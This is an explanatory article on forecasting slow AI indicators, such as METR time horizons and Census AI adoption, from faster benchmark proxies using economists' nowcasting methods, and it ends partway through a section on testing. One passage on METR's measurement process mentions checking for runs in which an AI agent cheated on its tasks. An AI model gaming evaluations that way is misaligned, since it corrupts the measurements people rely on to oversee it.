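# Forecasting slow AI capability and risk indicators from faster proxy measurements

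## Slow indicators, fast proxies and forecast skill

Forecasting from proxies means using quantities that are easier to observe to estimate one that is hard to observe in time. Economists estimate the current quarter's output from monthly figures, weeks before the official number is available. Hydrologists predict a river's summer flow from the winter's snow, and medical researchers sometimes judge a drug by a blood test because survival data would take years. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. Data on how long a task an AI system can finish unaided, or how many firms use AI, often arrive late or are very expensive to collect, while scores on standard tests are cheaper and come sooner.

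The *target indicator* is the quantity a forecaster wants to know. A *proxy* is a measurement that is available sooner or costs less than the target and carries information about it. The same measurement can be the target in one forecast and a proxy in another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete, and many forecasters treat its figure as their target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a success rate for agents on the company's own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In a forecast of that rate, METR's figure would be a proxy.

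### Three meanings of "slow"

An indicator can be slow because its value changes gradually, because measuring it costs so much that new readings are rare, or because the people who collect the data publish them months later. The last known value is a good estimate of the current one in the first case, but in the other two the indicator may have doubled since it was measured.

The share of US firms that use AI is measured often but changes slowly. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, with a last reading of 19.8%. A forecast of no change from any reading in that period would have been off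 by at most about three percentage points over those months.

A gradual indicator can still change substantially within a year. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that adoption grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, over the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to about 9.6%. The series can also fall. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* weighted the survey answers by employment and found a one-point drop, to 11%.

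Reported adoption also depends on the wording of the survey question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services"; since then it has asked about use in any business function. Reported adoption at the end of 2025 was about 18%, nearly double the September figure, and much of the increase presumably comes from the broader question. In manufacturing, the reported share rose by 159% between the old series and the new. Weighting also changes the result. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports a share of 18% when every firm counts equally and 32% when firms are weighted by employment. A forecast of "AI adoption" therefore can't be scored until someone specifies the survey question and the weighting.

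In the same survey, the Bureau asked firms extra questions about how they use AI from November 17, 2025 to February 8, 2026. It announced the release of the answers on May 7, in its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), when the newest were three months old and the oldest nearly six. That delay matters little for a share that moves a point or two in that time, but figures for a quantity that doubles every few months would be badly out of date.

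### Benchmarks, the time horizon and the ECI

METR's measure is such a quantity, and METR developed it in response to a weakness of ordinary tests. Evaluators usually run an AI model on a set of tasks, called a *benchmark*, and count its successes. METR researcher David Rein described the usual pattern in *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025. Models do very poorly on a new benchmark and then improve until it saturates, meaning that scores reach 100% or a somewhat lower ceiling set by errors in the tasks. After that, the benchmark no longer separates a good model from a better one, so no single benchmark can track progress over many years.

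METR's solution was to put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. Picking out which of a few files is likely to hold a password takes a person seconds, while repairing a neural network with scrambled internal representations of words takes an engineer roughly eight hours. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps a single very slow attempt from dominating the average.

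METR then runs each model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human task length. If L is the length of the task, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At L = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% *time horizon*. In general the time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It says nothing about how long the AI itself works. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean a coin flip on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at around a third of them and always failed at another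 third, with mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon metric, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth may have accelerated since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months.

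METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. It launches six runs per task, about 1,000 in all. These could in theory finish in a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and staff must check for runs in which the agent cheated. METR also leaves out some models. In early September 2026, its tracker had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

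The two weeks matter less than the gaps between measurements, because with a doubling time of four months the horizon grows by only about 9% in a fortnight. METR's tracker gained no new model between May 8 and the start of September 2026, nearly four months, so a reader who took the latest entry for the current state of the art would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of about two if the trend had held. The May entry was itself uncertain, because METR warned that its tasks could not support reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR's November update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in its text, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

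The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is easier to produce and covers many of the same models. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. Epoch calculates the scores by estimating the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. Four benchmark results are enough to include a model. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other. In theory, a gain of ten points represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, which makes the ECI an obvious proxy for it.

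### Nowcasts, forecasts and hindcasts

A *nowcast* estimates the target's present or very recent value before anyone has measured or published it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, discusses one by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd inferred from Anthropic's internal capability index that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate fills the gap left by METR's slow measurements. Such estimates are necessary for a fast-moving target but mostly unnecessary for the Census share.

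Naam thinks the number is badly misleading because AI does much worse on real work inside AI companies. There, he finds 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Much of the disagreement is about what to forecast, since Todd could be right about what METR would measure and still be very wrong about what AI does in a working laboratory.

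A *forecast* refers to a later date, and its *lead time* is the interval between making it and that date. The Census Bureau asks firms about their plans to use AI in the next six months, which gives a proxy with a lead time of half a year. Its record so far is mixed. Early in 2024, 5.4% of firms used AI and the expected share for early autumn was 6.6%, as Fortune (2024) reported from a paper by Bureau researchers. Allen's growth figures imply that the share in September was only about 5.7%. The plans were more accurate a year later. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption was in line with that by the end of June.

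Waiting for such outcomes takes time, so forecasters also test methods on the past. A *hindcast* is a forecast for a past date that uses only what people knew before it. It's easy to break this condition by accident because providers revise their figures. Epoch refits its whole index as new results come in, so a model's score may change even if nobody has retested the model. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models when it enlarged its set of tasks in January, and in March it corrected a mistake in its statistical procedure. A hindcast for December 2025 therefore has to start from the values published at that time. Today's values include later information, which will make the method look more accurate than it is.

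### Measuring skill

An error means little by itself. Missing by two percentage points is poor if anyone could have come within one, and good if the obvious guess was off by ten. Forecasters therefore compare a method with a *reference forecast*, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that the method must beat. *Skill* is the share of the reference's error that the method removes:

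Skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the method) / (mean squared error of the reference)

A perfect method has a skill of 1, a method as accurate as the reference has a skill of 0, and a worse method has a negative skill with no lower limit. For example, if a method has a root-mean-square error of 0.3 and the reference has 0.6, their mean squared errors are 0.09 and 0.36, so the skill is 1 − 0.09/0.36 = 0.75. Halving the root-mean-square error gives a skill of 0.75 rather than 0.5 because the formula uses squared errors.

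The Census plans show how the formula behaves with little data. In 2024 the plans missed by about 0.9 points, while a "no change" forecast from 5.4% would have missed by about 0.3. In 2025 the plans were almost exactly right, while "no change" would have missed by about two points if adoption started that year near 7% (an interpolation from Allen's figures). The plans' skill is −8 on 2024 alone and about 0.8 over both years. Survey noise could account for a good part of these small errors, and two forecasts are too few to rank methods.

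The choice of reference forecast can matter more than the forecasting method. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI finds a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At 14 points a year, a "no change" forecast is seven points too low after six months, and the direction of that error is known in advance.

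Suppose the index typically scatters around its trend by two points. The mean squared error is then 4 for "the trend continues" and 49 + 4 = 53 for "no change". An elaborate proxy method with a typical error of three points has a mean squared error of 9. Its skill is 0.83 against "no change" but −1.25 against the trend, so it is less accurate than simply extending the trend line. A longer lead time makes the method look even better against "no change", because the error of "no change" keeps growing with the trend.

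A flat reference is useful for some purposes. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* compares recent economic data with a distribution centred on each indicator's fitted 2010 level. The lab chose this reference deliberately, so that the persistence of an old trend would count as evidence of an AI-driven takeoff in growth. Capital's share of income is therefore labelled "strong evidence" although it is continuing its historical upward trend. This may suit the lab's question, but a forecaster who scored a method against a flat reference would be giving it credit for including a trend that was already known.

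"The trend continues" is also an incomplete forecast without a starting value and an assumed future pace (the initial condition and the input). The pace depends on which years are included in the fit. Over twelve months, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the time horizon by 3.3, while a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 8. Evaluators should fix the reference forecast before seeing the outcomes, because otherwise they can too easily choose one that the forecast being tested will beat.

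### Why growth calls for logarithms

These multiplications are the reason forecasters work with the logarithm of the time horizon and leave the hours alone. If a quantity starts at y₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months

log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/d

This is a straight line, and one unit on its scale is one doubling, so errors measure the ratio between the forecast and the true value. If the true horizon is eight hours, forecasts of four and sixteen hours are each off by one doubling, but in hours the second error is twice the first. Measuring errors in doublings also keeps the longest horizons from dominating an average over several dates. In hours, a forecast of half the true value is off by half an hour when the horizon is one hour and by eight hours when it is sixteen. After squaring, the later error weighs 256 times as much, so a score in hours would reflect little except the last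 few models. If the errors of 0.3 and 0.6 in the worked example were in doublings, they would correspond to typical misses by factors of about 1.23 and 1.52.

The ECI needs no such transformation, since equal steps on it already correspond roughly to equal ratios of the time horizon. Shares need a different transformation because they cannot exceed 100%. The Stanford lab converts its shares to logits, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower bound.

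The logarithmic scale also makes it easy to convert a measurement error into a shift in dates. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* notes that a tenfold error in the measured horizons would shift the arrival of a given capability by only around two years, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the completion times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the faster pace. The analysis could not test whether METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, a bias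 that could change the doubling time too.

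## Statistical methods for combining fast and slow measurements

METR's time horizon and the benchmark scores that could serve as its proxies are published on different dates and have errors of different sizes. Economists face the same problem when they estimate quarterly gross domestic product (GDP), and the methods below come from their work. The first official estimate of US GDP appears about a month after the quarter ends, and the euro area's appears two to three weeks later (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013, *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*).

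Monthly proxies come out in the meantime, but on different dates. In the release calendar of January 2011, the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's business survey appeared ten days before the end of the month it described. Industrial production came out two weeks after the month ended, and imports and exports came out 43 days after. On any given day, some series therefore run up to the present while others stop a month or two earlier, a pattern economists call the *ragged edge*. A nowcasting method has to relate monthly numbers to quarterly ones and handle the missing months.

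### Bridge equations

The traditional approach in central banks is to convert the proxy to the target's frequency and then run an ordinary regression, known as a *bridge equation*. With one proxy it has the form

y_q = β₀ + λy_{q−1} + β₁X_q + β₂X_{q−1} + … + e_q

where y_q is GDP growth in quarter q, X_q is the proxy's value for the whole quarter and e_q is the error. Ordinary least squares gives the coefficients.

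For many proxies, X_q is simply the average of three months. Monthly growth rates need more care, because quarterly growth compares the total for one quarter with the total for the quarter before. If x is the growth rate in a single month, growth in the second quarter is approximately

X = (x_Feb + 2x_Mar + 3x_Apr + 2x_May + x_Jun) / 3

Growth in February and March counts because it lifts the level at which the second quarter starts above the first quarter's average.

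*MIDAS and bridge equations* (Schumacher, 2014) describes a forecaster who wants to estimate GDP growth for the second quarter and has industrial production data up to April. The forecaster first fits an autoregression, which predicts each month's value from earlier months, and uses it to fill in May and June. The formula above then combines the published and predicted months into X. The forecaster estimates the bridge equation on data up to the first quarter and inserts X to get the nowcast.

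The published figures for February, March and April carry six of the formula's nine units of weight, so the predictions for May and June carry only a third, even though they cover two of the quarter's three months. But those predictions use only the proxy's own past values, so the nowcast will miss a turn in the economy in May until the May figure comes out. Each equation also usually contains only one or a few proxies, and forecasters with many proxies often average the nowcasts from many equations.

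### Mixed-data sampling

Fixed weights waste information if some months are better guides to GDP than the formula assumes. Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov (2004), in *The MIDAS Touch*, introduced *mixed-data sampling* (MIDAS), which regresses the slow series directly on many readings of the fast one. For nowcasting, the equation is

y_{q+h} = β₀ + λy_q + β₁(b₀x_m + b₁x_{m−1} + … + b_K x_{m−K}) + e

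Here q is the latest quarter with a GDP figure, h is the number of quarters from q to the target, and m is the latest month with a proxy reading.

A free coefficient for every month would soon exhaust the data, so MIDAS makes the weights follow a curve with very few parameters. A popular choice is the exponential Almon curve,

b_k = exp(θ₁k + θ₂k²) / Σⱼ exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²), with j running from 0 to K

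The division makes the weights sum to one. If both parameters are zero, every month counts equally. With θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = −0.1 and six months of data, the weights from the latest month to the earliest are about 0.31, 0.28, 0.21, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03, so the two latest months get more than half of the total. Raising θ₁ to 0.4 moves the peak to two months before the latest reading. Nonlinear least squares estimates the parameters from the data, but its search can end at different values depending on where it starts.

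A regression with a free coefficient for each month needs 17 coefficients to use 17 monthly growth rates of a proxy. A bridge equation needs only five, and MIDAS only three.

MIDAS also doesn't require a forecast of the proxy, because it relates GDP directly to the proxy readings already available. But it requires a separate equation for each forecast horizon and each set of available readings. Schumacher notes that this direct approach generally does better when the model is wrong in some way, whereas forecasting the proxy month by month should do better if the model is right.

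He compared the methods on euro-area GDP, using about 70 monthly proxies one at a time and re-estimating each equation on a rolling 96-month window. The reference forecast was an autoregression of GDP growth. For nowcasts made in the last month of a quarter between 2010 and 2013, the median MIDAS equation had a mean squared error 1.25 times the reference's (a skill of −0.25), and the median bridge equation had one 1.75 times the reference's (a skill of −0.75).

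In 2008 and 2009 the ratio had been 0.68 for both. Much of the reversal came from the reference, whose mean squared error fell from 2.26 to 0.10 after the recession. A proxy can add little when a simple rule is already accurate. Averaging the nowcasts from different proxies was more reliable and clearly beat naive references in both periods, although neither MIDAS nor bridge equations were consistently more accurate than the other. Schumacher used revised data throughout, so the test doesn't account for errors in first-published figures.

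### Dynamic factor models

Many monthly series rise and fall together, and equations with one proxy each make no use of that. A *dynamic factor model* assumes that a few hidden factors, roughly the state of the economy, drive all the series. With a single factor F, the model consists of two equations:

x_{i,t} = μ_i + λ_i F_t + ξ_{i,t}

F_t = aF_{t−1} + u_t

The first equation, the measurement equation, expresses each proxy i as the sum of a constant, the factor multiplied by a loading λ_i, and noise specific to that proxy. The second, the transition equation, describes how the factor changes from one month to the next. A model written as a measurement equation and a transition equation is in *state-space form*. Regressing GDP growth on the estimated factor gives the nowcast, ŷ = α + βF̂.

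Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, built a dynamic factor model with two factors and about 200 US series, and estimated it in two steps. First, they cut every series off at the date where the least timely one ended, so that no values were missing. They then extracted principal components, the weighted averages that account for most of the common movement, and used them in place of the factors to estimate the loadings, noise and dynamics. Second, they restored the recent data and re-estimated the factors with a Kalman smoother, a version of the Kalman filter that also uses later readings to improve earlier estimates.

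### A Kalman update with numbers

The *Kalman filter* alternates between predicting a hidden state and correcting the prediction when a reading arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state is the time horizon of the best AI model, measured as the base-2 logarithm of hours. Before any new reading, the estimate is 3 (eight hours), with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. A benchmark result, converted to the same scale, then implies a value of 4 (16 hours). Such readings have a known standard deviation of 0.6 doublings.

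The weight on the reading depends on the two variances, P = 0.8² = 0.64 for the prior and R = 0.6² = 0.36 for the reading:

K = P / (P + R) = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36) = 0.64

Revised estimate = 3 + 0.64 × (4 − 3) = 3.64

Revised variance = (1 − 0.64) × 0.64 ≈ 0.23

The revised horizon is 12.5 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.48 doublings, which is lower than that of either the prior or the reading. If the proxy is measured on its own scale with loading λ, the weight becomes λP / (λ²P + R). The weight is zero if the proxy does not respond to the state (λ = 0).

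The prediction step moves the estimate forward in time. If the horizon doubles every four months, the estimate a month later is 3.64 + 0.25 = 3.89, or about 14.8 hours. The variance also increases, because growth is irregular. Adding 0.06 for the month gives 0.29, or a standard deviation of 0.54. This prediction is the prior for the next reading.

Giannone and colleagues handle the ragged edge by treating a missing reading as one with infinite noise variance. As R goes to infinity, K goes to zero, so the missing reading doesn't change the prediction. A series that stops early still contributes to later estimates. If one series ends in May and another in June, only the second directly corrects the June estimate, but the first has already improved the May estimate, which the transition equation uses to predict June.

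The same technique can be used to include a quarterly target in a monthly model, by treating it as a monthly series with two of every three values missing. It would work equally well for an AI series measured at irregular intervals.

### Tracing a revision to the news

In the worked example the estimate moved because the reading was one doubling higher than expected. Economists call this difference between a reading and its prediction the *news*. Bańbura and colleagues show that, for fixed parameters and unrevised past data, the change in a nowcast is a weighted sum of the news in all the new releases:

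New nowcast − old nowcast = Σⱼ δⱼ × (xⱼ − expected xⱼ)

Each weight δⱼ reflects how noisy the release is and how closely it relates to the target. A month after the first update, a reading of 3.89 would cause no revision, even though it is above the previous estimate of 3.64, because the trend already implied that value.

The weights also account for overlap between releases. Suppose a second proxy had arrived alongside the first in the first update, with a reading of 2.8, a standard deviation of 0.8 and errors unrelated to those of the first. The weights would be 0.47 on the first proxy and 0.26 on the second. The first contributes 0.47 × 1 = 0.47 and the second 0.26 × (−0.2) ≈ −0.05, for a revised estimate of 3.42, or 10.7 hours. The first proxy's weight is lower than the 0.64 it had alone because the second proxy now provides some of the same information.

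Bańbura and colleagues applied the decomposition to the US nowcast for the fourth quarter of 2008. Industrial production for September, published in mid-October, had the largest effect and lowered the nowcast substantially. News from financial markets was also sizeable, but it raised the estimate on some days and lowered it on others. Daily data accounted for only 8% of the decline in the model's uncertainty before the official GDP release.

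Bridge equations and MIDAS cannot produce this decomposition by themselves, because they do not jointly predict all the releases. When a data provider recalculates old values, as Epoch does with the ECI, the forecaster also has to separate the effect of the recalculation from genuine news.

### The record of GDP nowcasts in ordinary times

Giannone and colleagues tested their model on the 40 quarters from 1995 through 2004, a period with only one mild recession. They grouped 35 data releases into 15 blocks per month and recalculated the nowcast after each block, using only the months of data that would have been available by then. They did not have the original figures for every series, so they used data as revised by March 2005. The test therefore reproduces the publication delays but not the errors in first estimates.

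The reference forecast was constant growth. The paper also compared the model with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects predictions in the middle of each quarter. To match the information available to the survey's forecasters, it used the model's results from the first week of the quarter's second month, just after the monthly employment report. The table shows each mean squared error divided by the reference forecast's, so values below 1 mean positive skill.

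| Quarters ahead | Factor model | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nowcast) | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.36 |

The nowcast, which used around 200 monthly series, had a skill of only 0.09, meaning that its typical error was about 5% smaller than that of a naive constant-growth forecast. With 40 quarters of data, a difference of that size could be due to chance. Beyond the current quarter, both the model and the professional forecasters did worse than the naive forecast.

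Accuracy improved as the quarter went on. During the first month the model did worse than a constant-growth forecast, and the release of industrial production, which still described the previous quarter, increased its error. The Philadelphia survey, the first release about the current month, reversed the increase. The model first beat constant growth when the employment report arrived at the start of the second month, and the 0.91 in the table comes from that point. From then on its error generally fell as more data arrived.

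Industrial production measures part of GDP directly, but it contributed little because the surveys and the employment report had already supplied most of the same information by the time it was published. If two series are perfectly correlated, only the one published first is useful to a nowcaster. An earlier version of the work, *Nowcasting GDP and Inflation* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2005), split each release's contribution into a part due to timeliness and a part due to economic content.

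A later test by Bańbura and colleagues removed the main weakness of the first by using, for most series, the figures that forecasters could have seen on each date. It evaluated a factor model with 24 series from 1995 to 2010. The error again fell through the quarter, and the model was about as accurate as professional forecasters and more accurate than the average of 23 bridge equations. Adding weekly and daily data did not noticeably improve it, so faster proxies do not always improve a forecast. Because the period includes the 2008–2009 recession, the test is a less clean measure of accuracy in ordinary times. Neither test covers the pandemic quarters of 2020.

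### What AI series lack

GDP nowcasters have a long, regular record of their target. Giannone and colleagues' data began in 1982, which gave them about 50 quarters before their first test nowcast. METR's January 2026 revision covered only 14 models. Fitting the MIDAS equation above, which has five coefficients, to 14 target values would leave eight degrees of freedom, because the first value serves only as a lag.

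Economists have also tried to nowcast from short histories. For *Nowcasting Real GDP Growth in The Bahamas*, Saboin, Guerrero and Mazzocca (2026) had quarterly GDP only from 2012 to 2023, at most 48 values. They had more than 300 candidate series, including satellite images of lights at night and internet searches. They produced over 1,800 nowcasts for each period with different combinations of variables and estimators, kept those with errors below the median, and averaged them. The averaged nowcast had an error of 0.72 percentage points, compared with 1.01 for a benchmark model designed by hand.

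That comparison is probably too favourable. Saboin and colleagues discarded the nowcasts with larger errors on the test data, then reported the error of the rest. Before this selection, the median error was just under 0.80 points, which still beats the benchmark, but they had also chosen the groups of variables for outperforming it. With few target values and many candidate proxies, some combination will fit the past well by luck. A forecaster who searched hundreds of AI benchmarks for the best predictor of 14 time horizons would run a greater risk of this.

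The strong trend in AI capability makes the problem worse. GDP nowcasters work with growth rates, which fluctuate around a fairly stable average. Time horizons and benchmark scores have both risen for years, and any two rising series correlate strongly, even if neither contains information about the other beyond the trend. Using changes instead of levels removes the trend but leaves a lot of noise. For example, if two successive models are three months apart and the horizon doubles every four months, the expected change is 0.75 doublings. If each horizon has an independent measurement error of 0.4 doublings, the error in the change is 0.4 × √2 ≈ 0.57 doublings, about three quarters of the expected change.

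The Kalman filter can handle irregular dates by having no reading on most days. Deciding what the hidden state represents is harder. A quarter has one GDP, but a new AI model may be a cheap one that scores below its predecessors, which does not mean the frontier has moved back. Forecasters usually take the best result so far as the target. That series stays flat until a better model is released, then jumps, whereas the standard filter assumes normally distributed changes of similar size from one period to the next.

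The Census Bureau's AI adoption survey, with about 26 readings a year, is much closer to the data economists designed these methods for. But the survey changed the wording of its question less than a year ago, so a model estimated on the old wording would need at least a new constant and perhaps a new loading.

A nowcast can still be useful when it relies on few data points. In the Kalman example, suppose the noise of 0.6 doublings was estimated by fitting a straight line between proxy and target for 14 past models. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true noise runs from about 0.43 to 0.99. Across that interval, the weight on the reading falls from 0.78 to 0.40, and the revised horizon falls from 13.7 to 10.5 hours. This range is narrower than the uncertainty the estimate already had, since one standard deviation either side of 12.5 hours runs from 8.9 to 17.4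 hours.

An unstable relation between proxy and target can do more damage. Suppose the benchmark in the example is close to saturation, so its reading is one doubling too low and comes out at 3. The prior implied the same reading, so the estimate stays at eight hours when it should have risen. The forecaster still becomes more confident in it, because the standard deviation falls from 0.8 to 0.48 whatever the reading.

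Adding proxies helps only if their errors are largely independent. Factor models can tolerate some correlation between errors when there are many series, because the errors then average out. But an error that all the benchmarks share does not average out, for instance if developers train their models for the kind of question used in benchmarks. The filter will treat the benchmark scores as independent evidence unless the forecaster models the shared error explicitly.

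AI researchers have more data across models than over time. A forecaster can study how benchmark scores relate to time horizons among all models that have both, instead of waiting for a long, regular time series. This still requires assuming that the relation will hold for the next model.

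## Predicting expensive AI tests from cheaper ones

METR needs a week or two to measure a model's time horizon, but developers usually publish ordinary benchmark scores on the day they release the model. A forecaster can use models that have both kinds of result to estimate how the two are related, then predict the time horizon of a model that so far has only benchmark scores. Evaluators rarely run the same benchmarks on every model, so the forecaster first has to put the scores on a common scale.

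### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale, and Epoch uses the same method in different units for the ECI. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

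On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, has a predicted score of σ(3 × (1.60 − 2.2)), or 14%. GPT-5, at 2.65, has a predicted score of 79%. Saturated benchmarks are poor proxies because, on this curve, a gain of 0.2 in capability adds 15 points to the score of a model at 50% but only two points at 95%, where noise can easily hide the gain.

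The data are 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, some from Epoch's own evaluations and some from outside sources. A full table would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths are missing. The method still works because two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through a third that shares a benchmark with each. Ho and colleagues kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks, to ensure enough overlap.

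They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. The fit takes a few seconds and estimates 253 parameters, with about five scores for each.

The scores alone do not determine the scale. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the slope of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. One unit on this scale is roughly 24 ECI points, judging by GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have values on both scales.

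The equation reproduces most scores fairly well. The average R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, is 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 results and 0.71 for those with more than 25. The equation does worse where developers have specialised, because a single number per model can't represent different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

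The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is hard to estimate because most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. If so, the first model to do well on one will look more capable than it is.

### From capability to time horizon

To turn capability into a time horizon, Ho and colleagues took the models that METR had measured, chose about 60% of them at random, and fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon. With H in minutes, the line is

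H = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 the exponent is 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58 ≈ 5.20, which gives a horizon of about 181 minutes. METR's first measurement was 137 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported at the time in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, METR put the figure at 214 minutes. The formula's estimate is 0.40 doublings above the first measurement and 0.24 below the second, while the two measurements are 0.64 doublings apart.

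The target also depends on how one analyses the human data. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. It is unreasonable to expect a proxy to predict a particular METR figure much more closely than that.

The table compares the formula's values with METR's for a few other models. METR's values for GPT-4 and o1 are the rounded figures in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and those for o3 and Grok 4 come from tdo.

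| Model | Capability C | Formula (minutes) | METR (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 4 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 | 40 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 92 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 | 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 137, later 214 |

The agreement is good, although some of these models may have been in the random draw used to fit the line. Claude Opus 4 fits less well. Its capability of 2.26 implies a horizon of 43 minutes, well under half of o3's, yet tdo gives both models the same 80% horizon of 20 minutes. This comparison is indirect because the formula is for the 50% horizon. Still, one would expect this mismatch if Anthropic's models are better at software than their general score implies, since METR's tasks mostly involve software.

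The predicted horizon is sensitive to small errors in estimated capability. One doubling of the horizon corresponds to ln 2 / 3.69 ≈ 0.19 capability units, or about 4.5 ECI points, which is close to the usual rule of thumb of five. An error of 0.1 units, less than the gap between o3 and GPT-5, changes the predicted horizon by 45%.

The formula also converts a trend in capability into a doubling time. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The paper's text gives the corresponding doubling time as around five months and a footnote gives it as about four. The formula agrees with the footnote:

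12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 4.1 months

Five months is the result at the slow end of the interval, and the fast end gives 3.4.

Ho and colleagues extend the trend by three years and forecast a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. At 4.4, the published formula instead gives about 115,000 minutes, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours, or 11 weeks if every hour of the day counts. The larger uncertainty is whether the line still holds at horizons more than 600 times as long as GPT-5's.

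There is some evidence that AI task difficulty does not rise linearly with the logarithm of human completion time, even within the range of the data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming a linear relationship. Difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

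This suggests that a forecaster could overestimate the horizons of later models. While models were crossing the flat stretch, a small gain in capability would have produced a large increase in horizon, so a line fitted partly to those models would be too steep for later ones. It is less clear how far this applies to METR's published values, because METR's own curve already assumes the proportional relation.

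### Testing the map on held-out models

On the 40% of models held out from fitting, the line had an R² of 0.85. R² on new data measures skill relative to a forecast that gives every model the average log horizon of the test set, so the line's squared error was 85% lower than that forecast's.

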